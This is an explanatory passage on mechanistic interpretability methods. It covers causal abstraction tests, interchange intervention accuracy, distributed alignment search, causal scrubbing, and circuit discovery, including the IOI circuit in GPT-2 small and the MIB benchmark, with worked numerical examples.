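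A mismatch doesn't show which part of the proposal is wrong. The network may compute *S* somewhere other than L3, or it may not compute *S* at all. To reject the graph itself, a researcher would have to try every place where *S* could be. The Stanford AI Lab calls the number of possible assignments in a modern network astronomically large.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the exact condition. Let *L* be the network, *H* the high-level model, and τ a function that translates the network's inputs, activations and interventions into those of the high-level model. Then *H* is a causal abstraction of *L* if, for every input *x* and every intervention *i* on the network,

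τ(*L*ᵢ(*x*)) = *H*_τ(*i*)(τ(*x*))

To test a proposed causal graph, we compute a result in two ways and check that the two results always agree. First, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into the terms of the high-level model that the graph describes. Then we translate the intervention into those terms and run the high-level model.

Experiments test a weaker relation than this, because an interchange intervention only inserts activations that some input actually produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls the weaker relation interchange abstraction. Researchers also usually compare only the final outputs, which, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out, does not check the high-level model's other variables or its arrows. For example, the test would not detect an extra variable in the high-level model that never affected the output.

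### Interchange intervention accuracy

Networks trained on realistic tasks rarely match a high-level model perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions on which the network gives the predicted output. If the network gives the predicted output on 39 of 50 base–source pairs, the IIA is 39/50 = 0.78.

Whether 0.78 is high depends on the task. Even a site with no influence on the output passes whenever the high-level model predicts that the output will stay the same. With a yes-or-no answer, this can easily happen on half the pairs, so 0.78 is only a little over halfway from chance to a perfect score. With a hundred equally common answers, chance would be about 0.01. In one experiment, *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) therefore scores pairs where the swap should change the variable separately from pairs where it should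 not.

The score is also only an estimate, because researchers test a sample of the possible pairs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a simple margin of error for *n* randomly drawn tests,

√(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*)

where δ is the accepted chance that the true value lies outside the margin. At 95 per cent confidence, a score of 0.78 has a margin of 0.19 with 50 tests and 0.04 with 1,000. This holds only if the researcher chooses *n* in advance. Someone who keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good needs the wider margins that Asiaee also derives.

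Running more tests doesn't help if they are the wrong kind. Asiaee notes that replacing each high-level variable with probability 0.1 is a much milder test than replacing each with probability 0.5, so the same graph can get different scores. An IIA therefore applies to a specific combination of graph, alignment map, input distribution and intervention distribution. It gives no direct evidence about inputs outside the tested input distribution.

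### Distributed alignment search

Assigning each variable to its own neurons can fail even when the graph is right. Geiger, Wu and colleagues show this with the small network mentioned earlier, which outputs "true" if both of its input bits are 1 but stores the bits after a rotation of 20 degrees. Its two neurons compute

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

and the output is true if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1.8. Suppose we guess that *h*₁ stores the first bit, and take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. The high-level model changes the first bit to 1 and outputs "true". In the network, *h*₁ changes from −0.34 to 0.60 while *h*₂ stays at 0.94. The total is 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

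This is the only one of the sixteen possible pairs that fails for *h*₁, so the wrong alignment map has an IIA of 15/16, or about 0.94. A researcher who tried only a few pairs could easily miss the problem.

The first bit is stored along the direction *w* = (0.94, 0.34), because 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂ equals *x*₁. We can swap the value along this direction and leave everything at right angles to it unchanged:

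new *h* = *h*(base) + [*w* · (*h*(source) − *h*(base))] *w*

For the pair above, the value along *w* is 0 in the base and 1 in the source, so we add (0.94, 0.34) to (−0.34, 0.94). The result is (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, and the network outputs "true". With this alignment map, all sixteen pairs match.

In a large network nobody knows the direction in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns it as follows:

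1. The researcher chooses a high-level variable, a place in the network (such as one layer at one token position) and a number of dimensions, *k*.
2. A rotation matrix *R* re-expresses the activations at that place along new axes, for both the base and the source.
3. The first *k* rotated coordinates of the source replace those of the base. The inverse rotation restores the original axes, and the network finishes its computation.
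4. A loss function compares the network's output with the high-level model's output after the same swap, and gradient descent adjusts *R* to reduce the loss.

The loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single correct answer is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the predicted answer. If *p* is 0.9, the loss is 0.11, and if *p* is 0.2, it is 1.61. Training adds up this loss over many pairs and changes only *R*, keeping the network's weights and the high-level model fixed.

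Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. Their high-level model had one variable per pair for whether its two objects were equal. In the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00. The best alignment from trying groups of whole neurons scored 0.60, and the groups of neurons closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73. A rival model, in which the network stores the identity of the first object, scored about 0.5, which is chance. The scores are the best of three runs, measured on the pairs used to train the rotation, so they don't show how well the alignment holds on new pairs.

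A second experiment shows that a variable can have the wrong label even when the score is perfect. Geiger, Wu and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model, after fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car". Their high-level model had one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. DAS again reached 1.00. But they could also split the subspace for the first variable almost perfectly into one part for each word, with an IIA of 0.98. The network was storing the two words at that point and had not yet reduced them to a relation. Swapping both words also changes the relation, so the original test could not distinguish a stored relation from a stored pair of words.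 The same check on the equality network scored 0.51, which suggests that this network does store equality.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation, so researchers no longer have to choose that size by hand. The paper applied the method to the language model Alpaca. More recently, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used DAS to argue that Llama handles cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition. However, a flexible search can also find alignments that score well but mean little. Geiger, Wu and colleagues could raise the IIA of even an untrained network once its hidden layer was large enough.

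### Searching for the right place

DAS learns a subspace at one site, so a researcher who doesn't know where a variable is must train a new rotation for every candidate site. PLOT shortens this search by comparing the effects of swaps. For many base–source pairs, it records how swapping each high-level variable changes the output, and how swapping each candidate site in the network does. It then uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two collections with the smallest total mismatch, to pair variables with the sites whose swaps have the most similar effects. It can first choose a layer and then search for smaller sites within it.

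Chang and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer language model, with multiple-choice questions such as which of four options gives the colour of the sky. Their high-level model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Running DAS at every layer took 510 minutes and gave an average IIA of 0.896. Using PLOT to choose the layers and running DAS only within them took 25 minutes and gave 0.875. PLOT makes it faster to locate a variable, but a person still has to propose the variable.

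### How a failed test can reveal a missing variable

An intermediate IIA doesn't tell a researcher how to improve the graph. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, address this by asking which inputs the graph fails on. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to read six tokens, *t*₀ to *t*₅, and evaluate a logical formula with three parts:

- *o*₁ is true if *t*₂ and *t*₄ differ.
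- *o*₂ is true if *t*₀ and *t*₅ differ.
- *o*₃ is true if *t*₁ and *t*₃ are the same.

The correct answer is *o*₅ = (*o*₁ AND *o*₂) OR *o*₃. They generated a dataset of 20,000 examples, although an appendix gives the number of training examples as 2,048. The model reached 99.7 per cent accuracy on test examples. Training used only inputs and answers, so the model could compute the answer another way, such as (*o*₁ OR *o*₃) AND (*o*₂ OR *o*₃), which always gives the same result. They kept only inputs that the model answered correctly, to separate mistakes in the explanation from mistakes by the model.

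The first high-level model contained only the final answer, *o*₅. DAS found *o*₅ almost perfectly at the last token position, as expected, because the network must produce the answer there. It also found an earlier site, at token position 77 in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78.

One can work out what this score might mean. Suppose the site stores only *o*₃, and the network computes *o*₄ = *o*₁ AND *o*₂ elsewhere. After a swap, the network combines *o*₃ from the source with *o*₄ from the base, whereas the hypothesis predicts the source's full answer. There are eight combinations of *o*₁, *o*₂ and *o*₃, and so 64 base–source pairs:

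| *o*₃ in the source | *o*₄ in the base and source | Pairs | Predicted output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Any values | 32 | True | True |
| False | Same value in both | 20 | That value | That value |
| False | True in base, false in source | 6 | False | True |
| False | False in base, true in source | 6 | True | False |

The outputs match on 52 of 64 pairs, so the IIA would be 0.81, close to the measured 0.78. A site with no influence would match on 34 pairs and score 0.53. All twelve mismatches occur when *o*₄ differs between the base and the source, so they are not random.

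Li and colleagues found this pattern without assuming what the site stored. They ran swaps between every pair of inputs in a sample and linked two inputs if the swap gave the predicted output in both directions. They then searched for large groups, called "buckets", in which at least 98 per cent of pairs were linked. Finding the largest group exactly is too slow, so they started from each of the ten inputs with the most links and kept adding whichever input left the group most densely linked.

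Almost all the inputs in the main bucket had *o*₄ false, which reduces the formula to *o*₅ = *o*₃, so a site that stores only *o*₃ looks as if it stores the whole answer. Most inputs in the other bucket had *o*₄ true. Swaps usually worked within a bucket and failed between buckets. The main bucket is better evidence because its inputs have different answers. When *o*₄ is true, the answer is always true, so a swap between two such inputs should change nothing, and even an irrelevant site would pass the test.

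Li and colleagues also trained two simple classifiers to predict which bucket a new input would fall into, one from the truth values of *o*₁, *o*₂ and *o*₃ and the other from the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Both worked on unseen inputs, and their predictions mostly matched, which suggests that the split into buckets was not just a product of the particular inputs sampled.

The split between the buckets suggested that *o*₄ was the missing variable, so the researchers added it and repeated the procedure. DAS found *o*₄ almost perfectly at position 81 in layer 7, and less well at position 78 in layer 5. They then sorted the inputs into two new buckets by whether swaps worked at the less accurate site, and found that *o*₁ was always false in the main bucket. From this they broke *o*₄ down into *o*₁ and *o*₂, which completed the graph. In the completed graph, *o*₁ and *o*₂ determine *o*₄,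 and *o*₄ and *o*₃ determine *o*₅.

They conclude that the model computes (*o*₁ AND *o*₂) OR *o*₃ rather than the equivalent formula (*o*₁ OR *o*₃) AND (*o*₂ OR *o*₃). The nearly perfect alignment for *o*₄ supports this, since the second formula has no such variable. The evidence would be stronger if they had also searched for the second formula's two intermediate variables, but their published alignment maps cover only *o*₁ to *o*₄.

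### Two tests on larger language models

Li and colleagues applied the same procedure to an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B. Each prompt listed ten statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about who had filled a certain container. The high-level model had one inner variable, the position of the relevant statement in the list. If Gemma finds the answer by position, copying this variable from a prompt about the third statement should make Gemma output the name in the third statement of the base prompt.

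At layer 15 this worked well for statements near the start or end of the list and poorly for those in the middle. Only 24 per cent of pairs among 512 prompts were linked. The main bucket held mostly questions about the first three statements and the last one. When Li and colleagues assigned new prompts to the bucket using only the statement's position, the IIA within it was 90 per cent, and when they used sparse autoencoder latents it was 98 per cent. The latents gave a more accurate boundary, but the position rule is easier to understand. Earlier researchers had found the weakness in the middle by checking each position by hand, so this experiment mainly confirms that the procedure can find a known failure.

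In the third experiment, Li and colleagues looked for where Llama-3.1-8B stores the language spoken in a city. The same activations carry the city's country, continent, location and time zone. They used a version of DAS with two training goals, under which a swap should change the model's answer about language but not its answers about the other attributes. On held-out pairs the IIA was only 14.3 per cent, and about 10 per cent of pairs were linked. Sorting the cities produced one bucket of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98 per cent. The other cities formed a loose group with a very low score.

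Li and colleagues interpret this as a subspace that separates a few major languages but has lost the finer detail. The high scores within the buckets are weak evidence for that. If both cities are English-speaking, the high-level model predicts that the answer will stay "English", so a subspace with no influence on language would also pass. The failed swaps between languages are more informative because they show that the method did not find a general variable for language.

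### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions usually test one or a few variables while the rest of the network runs normally. In 2022, the AI safety group Redwood Research proposed *Causal Scrubbing*, which tests the whole hypothesis at once. It replaces as many activations as possible with activations from other inputs, making only replacements that should be harmless if the hypothesis is correct. It then measures how much of the network's performance remains.

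For example, suppose a network takes three numbers and decides whether the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), we can replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3. B's replacement can come from a different input, as long as its second number is greater than 3. C's can come from any input. The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, choosing random replacements for each component's inputs, then for the inputs to those.

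An interchange intervention often changes the value of a high-level variable, and the graph must predict the new output. Causal scrubbing instead keeps the relevant high-level values the same, so the network should perform as well as before if the graph is correct. It also tests the claim that the parts left out of the graph carry no relevant information about the input. Redwood Research takes every replacement activation from a real input because zeros and averages can cause unusual behaviour.

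Redwood Research tested the method on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. According to the hypothesis, three attention heads supply the relevant information. Two check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and the third checks that no closing parenthesis comes too early. The researchers then added claims about how the heads do this. They measured performance on a scale where 100 per cent is the original model's loss and 0 per cent is its loss when the correct answers are shuffled. Performance was 88 per cent with a detailed account of the first two heads, 84 per cent with one of the third, and 72 per cent with both. The test of both accounts combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. More detailed hypotheses allow more replacements, so any error in them has more chances to lower performance.

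For induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text, a simple version of the usual explanation recovered only 35 per cent of performance. The researchers raised this to 86 per cent by adding more routes for information, including one that lets the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one. The test helped them improve the explanation, much as sorting the inputs did for Li and colleagues.

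A high causal scrubbing score does not prove that a hypothesis is correct. A hypothesis under which every detail matters allows no replacements, so it scores 100 per cent without explaining anything. If two features always occur together in the dataset, the test cannot show which one a component detects. If part of the network works against the behaviour, leaving that part out of the hypothesis improves performance and can hide other omissions.

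Middling scores are hard to interpret too. Some months after the article appeared, one of its authors commented, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and proposed judging explanations by whether they help with a practical task, such as finding inputs that fool the model. The low scores contributed to the team's decision to stop working on interpretability. Another commenter reported better results for networks trained on modular arithmetic, where the published explanations did quite well when tested.

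### Where the hypothesis comes from

In all these tests, researchers first propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network, an approach *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". *Programmable Semantic Interventions* objects that this requires them to specify an algorithm before studying the model, which limits the method to tasks for which someone can write one down. That is easy for adding numbers or evaluating a formula, but nobody has a full algorithm for most of what a language model does, such as judging whether a request is harmful.

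Li and colleagues reduce this burden by starting from the output alone and using the failures to find where a variable is missing. Someone still has to look at the buckets and recognise what separates them. In the logic task, the researchers knew the formula and gave one of their classifiers the values of *o*₁, *o*₂ and *o*₃. With Llama, the labels of the sparse autoencoder latents gave only weak hints, and the pattern became clear when the researchers looked at the cities. They describe the method as a structured search over programs for a task that someone has already specified. Most of their hypotheses involve a single variable. With several interacting variables, small errors can add up until the graph is no longer accurate on any large group of inputs.

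## How are causal graphs found without a hypothesis about the algorithm?

Researchers who have no algorithm in mind can start from the network's own computation graph and remove the parts that a behaviour doesn't need. If what remains can still produce the behaviour, they call it a circuit. The variables in a circuit are usually attention heads and MLPs, although some researchers use sparse autoencoder latents instead. The search for a circuit, called circuit discovery, typically has four steps:

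1. The researcher chooses a task, a set of prompts and a measure of performance. The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the network's raw score (logit) for the right next token minus its score for a particular wrong one.
2. The researcher pairs each prompt with a contrasting prompt that changes the feature of interest and keeps the rest.
3. While the network processes the original prompt, the researcher replaces one component's output with the output it had on the contrasting prompt, and records how far the logit difference moves.
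4. After doing this for every component, the researcher keeps those with large effects and checks whether they can perform the task on their own.

The replacement in step 3, called activation patching, is the same operation as an interchange intervention, but without a high-level model to predict the result. The researcher still makes an important assumption in choosing the contrasting prompt, because that choice largely determines what task the circuit performs. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a contrasting prompt that swaps the correct name for a random one. The resulting circuit explains how the network prefers the correct name to a random name, which is a narrower task than producing the correct name.

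### Patching paths as well as components

Activation patching tests the variables of a causal graph by measuring a component's total effect on the output, so it can't show whether a head affects the output directly or through a later head. To test the arrows between variables, researchers use path patching, in which they send the replaced value only along chosen paths, such as the one into a particular later head, while everything else receives the normal value.

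Both methods are slow. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, so patching every head once takes 144 forward passes (runs of the network from input to output) for each pair of prompts. Any head can send information to any head in a later layer, so there are 9,504 possible connections between heads alone, and each needs its own pass.

### ACDC and gradient approximations

Automatic circuit discovery (ACDC), introduced in 2023, automates choosing the arrows, or edges. It goes through the edges of the computation graph and removes each one if the performance measure stays within a set tolerance without it. This takes one forward pass per candidate edge.

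Because ACDC removes edges cumulatively, it handles redundancy differently from patching one part at a time. In the earlier example, where the output is the larger of two equal mediators, patching each alone suggests that neither matters. ACDC removes whichever it tests first and then must keep the other. The resulting circuit performs the task but lacks a part the network also uses.

Attribution patching estimates every effect at once. According to Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, it needs only two forward passes, one per prompt, and one backward pass, which computes gradients. If *m* is the logit difference and *f* is a component's output, the estimated effect of patching is

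Δ*m* ≈ (∂*m*/∂*f*) · (*f*(contrast) − *f*(original))

For example, suppose a head outputs (2.0, 1.0) on the original prompt and (0.5, 1.5) on the contrasting one, and the gradient is (0.4, −0.2). The estimate is 0.4 × (−1.5) + (−0.2) × 0.5 = −0.7. Edge attribution patching (EAP) does the same for edges, using the change in the sender's output and the gradient at the receiver's input.

The estimate assumes that the gradient is constant between the two values. This is false in the earlier example, where the output equals *x* up to a ceiling of 1. Patching *x* from 3 to 0 lowers the output by 1, but the estimate is zero because the gradient at 3 is zero. The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two values. With five points, at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0, the gradient is 1 at the first and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate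 is 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6. More points bring the estimate closer to the true −1. The number of passes grows with the number of points, but not with the number of edges.

Other methods use gradient descent to learn a mask, made up of numbers that set how much of each component or edge to keep. The training objective preserves the network's behaviour and penalises large masks. A mask can account for several components at once, but training it takes more memory or time than attribution patching.

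Researchers disagree about how much accuracy the faster methods lose. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits of equal size in four language models. Circuits found by ACDC kept 79 to 99 per cent of the full model's accuracy, while those found by EAP-IG kept 2 to 15 per cent. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) reports that ACDC did much worse than EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and took 3,322 seconds, compared with 87 for EAP-IG. But Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's low score to their conversion of its edges into a fixed number of components. Neither experiment establishes which method is better in general.

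### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-known circuit comes from GPT-2 small, which was orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of 2022. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

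The researchers generated prompts from 15 templates. GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. The contrasting prompts used three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, David gave a drink to", so no name was repeated and there was no single right answer.

One can solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appear twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together do roughly this. They worked backwards from the output, first patching each head's direct path to it. Three late heads, which attend mainly to "Mary", made a large positive contribution. The researchers suspected that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, so they calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among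 the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They called the three heads name movers.

The researchers next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". A head computes where to attend by comparing a query vector from the current position with key vectors from earlier ones. By patching the paths into the name movers' queries, the researchers found four heads, which they called S-inhibition heads, that reduce the name movers' attention to the subject. They then patched the paths into those heads and found others that detect the repeated name.

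| Class of head | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | Do the same job by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | Move this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns the name movers away from "John" |
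| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name mover | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are disabled |

Wang and colleagues also tested what information passes between the heads. Changing the position signal from the duplicate token and induction heads reduced the logit difference by at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. The duplicate token and induction heads therefore mainly pass on where the first "John" is, rather than which name is repeated.

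The researchers were surprised to find backup heads. When they disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over. They suggested that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, might have led the model to develop these backups, but did not test this.

### Testing the circuit

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over the contrasting prompts. They didn't average over the original prompts because that would have preserved the information that one name is repeated. They then measured three properties, using *F* for the average logit difference, *M* for the full model and *C* for the circuit.

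Faithfulness is how closely the circuit's performance matches the model's, measured by |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's score of 3.56.

A circuit can be faithful and still omit much of what the network uses. Suppose a network contains two identical circuits and succeeds if either works. One of them alone matches the whole network, but if we disable that one in both, the network still succeeds and the explanation has nothing left. Completeness therefore requires

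|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

to be small for every set *K* of heads in the circuit. With 26 heads there are about 67 million such sets, so the researchers tested a sample. The difference was small when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they built sets head by head to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The circuit failed this test, and most of the sets that exposed the failure mixed heads from several classes in no obvious pattern.

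Minimality means that the circuit contains no unnecessary heads. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head matter. Once that set was removed, removing the head as well changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value. This threshold is low, but the test justifies including the backup heads, which matter only once the name movers are removed.

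The researchers did not intervene on MLPs in their main experiments. In a preliminary test, GPT-2 small still performed well when they disabled any one MLP after the first layer, but it could not do the task when they disabled all of these MLPs together. The 26 heads therefore show in detail how attention moves information, but they are not a complete causal graph of the behaviour.

### What later work changed

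Later researchers automated much of the search and found that backup heads were a more general problem. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) patched the main name movers and the backup name movers separately. The main heads had an effect of only 0.14, because the backups compensated for them, while the backups had an effect of 0.74. When the researchers prevented this compensation by holding various later heads at their normal values, the effect of the main heads rose to 1.16 and that of the backups fell to 0.60.

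JuntaLearner is a discovery method based on this idea. It patches sets of heads while holding some later heads fixed, finds which sets have the largest effects, and gradually shrinks the sets to separate important heads from the rest. The compute it needs does not grow with the number of candidate components, and it does not assume that the effect of a set is the sum of its members' effects.

Seth and colleagues found that circuits with different components can perform the same task. They ran six discovery methods on GPT-2 small and compared the top 15 components from each with 15 heads from Wang and colleagues' 2022 circuit. Three methods based on attribution patching each recovered nine or ten of those heads. A method called CD-T, which tracks how much each component contributes to the relevant part of later activations, recovered none. Yet its circuit scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two tests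 of faithfulness, where 1 means matching the full model. Twelve of its top 15 components were MLPs, which Wang and colleagues had left for future work.

Some researchers still treat the 2022 circuit as ground truth. *IBCircuit* (2026), for example, scores methods by how many components of earlier published circuits they recover and how many others they include. This score measures agreement with earlier work, so it would penalise a method for finding relevant MLPs that the earlier researchers had not looked for.

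### Five criteria

In their survey, Mueller and colleagues list five criteria for a circuit. Three are faithfulness, completeness and minimality, which Wang and colleagues measured. The other two are generalisation and interpretability. A circuit generalises if it still captures the model's behaviour outside the distribution of the dataset used to find it, and it is interpretable if people can understand it.

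Making a circuit more faithful, complete, minimal or easy to understand can make it worse on another of these criteria. The entire network is perfectly faithful and complete, but neither minimal nor easy to understand. Removing backup heads makes a circuit smaller and may barely affect its ordinary performance, but the circuit then wrongly predicts what happens when the main heads fail. Splitting heads into directions can make a circuit easier to interpret but larger and less faithful.

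Minimality can also conflict with generalisation, because a component that matters only on unusual inputs looks superfluous on the prompts used to find the circuit. Wang and colleagues correctly expected from their circuit that repeating the indirect object would cause errors. They wrote prompts that repeated both names, for example by inserting "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 23 per cent of these prompts, compared with 0.7 per cent of the originals. But the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern that did not occur in the original prompts and that the circuit did not explain.

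The survey also points out that researchers use "faithfulness" in two senses. Some want a circuit to match everything the model does, including its mistakes, while others want only the components that improve performance. Negative name movers belong in a circuit only under the first sense, because removing them raises the logit difference.

### How much the score depends on the test

Even researchers who agree on a definition of faithfulness can get very different scores, depending on what they put in place of the components outside the circuit. Seth and colleagues compared two choices in CircuitKIT, a software library released in July 2026. Their patching test gives the outside components the activations from the contrasting prompt. Their ablation test sets those components to zero. Both report

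(circuit − contrast) / (original − contrast)

where each term is a logit difference, and "original" and "contrast" refer to the full model on the two prompts. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the model's performance on the original prompt.

They used EAP-IG to find circuits in six language models on two tasks, IOI and "greater-than", in which the model must produce a number larger than one in the prompt. The patching score was at least 0.91 in all twelve cases, but the ablation score ranged from 0.24 to 1.00. Both extremes came from IOI:

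| Model | Patching score on IOI | Ablation score on IOI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Phi-2 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The two tests differ in how much information the circuit has to supply. The contrasting prompt still provides whatever the two prompts share, such as the grammar of the sentence, so the circuit has to supply only the difference. Setting components to zero removes the shared information too. A low ablation score alone isn't enough to tell whether the circuit lacks parts the task needs or the zeros have pushed the network into a state it never normally enters.

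High patching scores are also less impressive when the circuit is large. In the Llama model, the circuit kept 371 of 528 components, or 70 per cent. Seth and colleagues found that their circuits always did better than random subgraphs of the same size, though in one case by a factor of only 1.2.

The two tests' results differed even more for a circuit for refusing harmful requests in a Qwen model. Under patching, the circuit recovered 85 per cent of the difference between the model's responses to harmful and benign requests. Under ablation, it scored −2.61, because the isolated circuit favoured complying with harmful requests. From the patching result alone, a reader might wrongly conclude that the circuit could refuse such requests without the rest of the network.

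### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tries to make methods comparable by fixing the models, prompts, contrasting prompts and measures. Its four tasks are IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and some test prompts are kept private.

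The benchmark's circuit track defines faithfulness as the fraction of the logit difference that a circuit recovers, where 0 means no better than replacing every component and 1 means the same as the full model. For example, if the logit difference is 4 in the full model and −4 with every component replaced, a circuit with a logit difference of 2 scores (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. A circuit without the negative heads might reach a logit difference of 6 and score 1.25.

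Mueller and colleagues test each method at circuit sizes from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the network's edges, because any single size would be arbitrary. They then calculate one number for each of the two senses of faithfulness. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, so scores above 1 increase it. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so any departure from the full model increases it, and 0 is best. CMD is more relevant to recovering the algorithm a network runs, because a circuit that outperforms the network does not describe it correctly.

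| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Llama-3.1, arithmetic | Llama-3.1, harder ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

These CMD scores from the original benchmark show that exact patching is not always better than a fast approximation. This may be because the researchers could only run it on fewer examples, or because it still tests edges one at a time and so misses interactions. EAP-IG was the best method on average, but both it and EAP did worse on the harder science questions than on IOI or arithmetic.

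Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report a competition on the benchmark in which three teams entered eight new circuit methods. The method that did best on CPR averaged the scores of several existing methods. It scored 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG, so its circuits favoured the right answer much more strongly than the full model did. The method that did best on CMD removed edges whose estimated effects changed sign between samples of the data. It scored 0.01 on IOI in Qwen-2.5, but did worse than plain EAP on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 (0.45 compared with 0.09). Arad and colleagues concluded that the best method depended on the measure.

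Results from autumn 2026 show the same disagreement between measures. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a method that learns to rank components, and reports CPRs of roughly 4 to 8 on an extended version of the benchmark. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that JuntaLearner beat that method's published circuits on CMD in the original benchmark's public tests. JuntaLearner also did better on two measures they introduced: "kill", the performance the model loses when the circuit is patched, and "net", which is kill minus the damage patching does to other tasks. These measures help exclude components that almost any task would need.

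### What a circuit leaves unexplained

A causal graph needs arrows between its variables and a rule for each one. A circuit supplies the arrows, but its rules are still the network's own weights. Wang and colleagues had to run separate experiments to find that certain heads copy names and others pass on positions. An automated method returns a list of components or edges without these descriptions. In their survey, Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend automated methods for finding where a behaviour arises, and methods such as DAS for testing a hypothesis about how the model produces it.

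The benchmark's other track uses interchange intervention accuracy to test such hypotheses. For addition, the high-level model has a variable for whether to carry a one from the units to the tens. Llama-3.1-8B answers 96 per cent of the addition problems correctly, and EAP-IG finds arithmetic circuits in it with a CMD that rounds to zero, which is nearly perfect. But when Mueller and colleagues used DAS to look for the carry variable, interchange intervention accuracy was only 65 per cent at the best layer. Llama may still carry the one, because DAS may have searched in the wrong place or in the wrong kind of subspace. The circuits' CMD does not show whether Llama does this or adds in some other way.

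## Do these tests single out one causal graph?

More than one causal graph can pass every test described so far. Statisticians call a model identifiable if only one set of parameter values is compatible with the data. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence and meets the criteria. Two graphs that pass the same tests may give different predictions for untested inputs, so the prediction depends on which graph the researcher happened to propose.

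### Listing the explanations of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports the most exhaustive search for rival circuits. The researchers trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two input bits is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could try every possible circuit. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 gave the right answer on all the test data.

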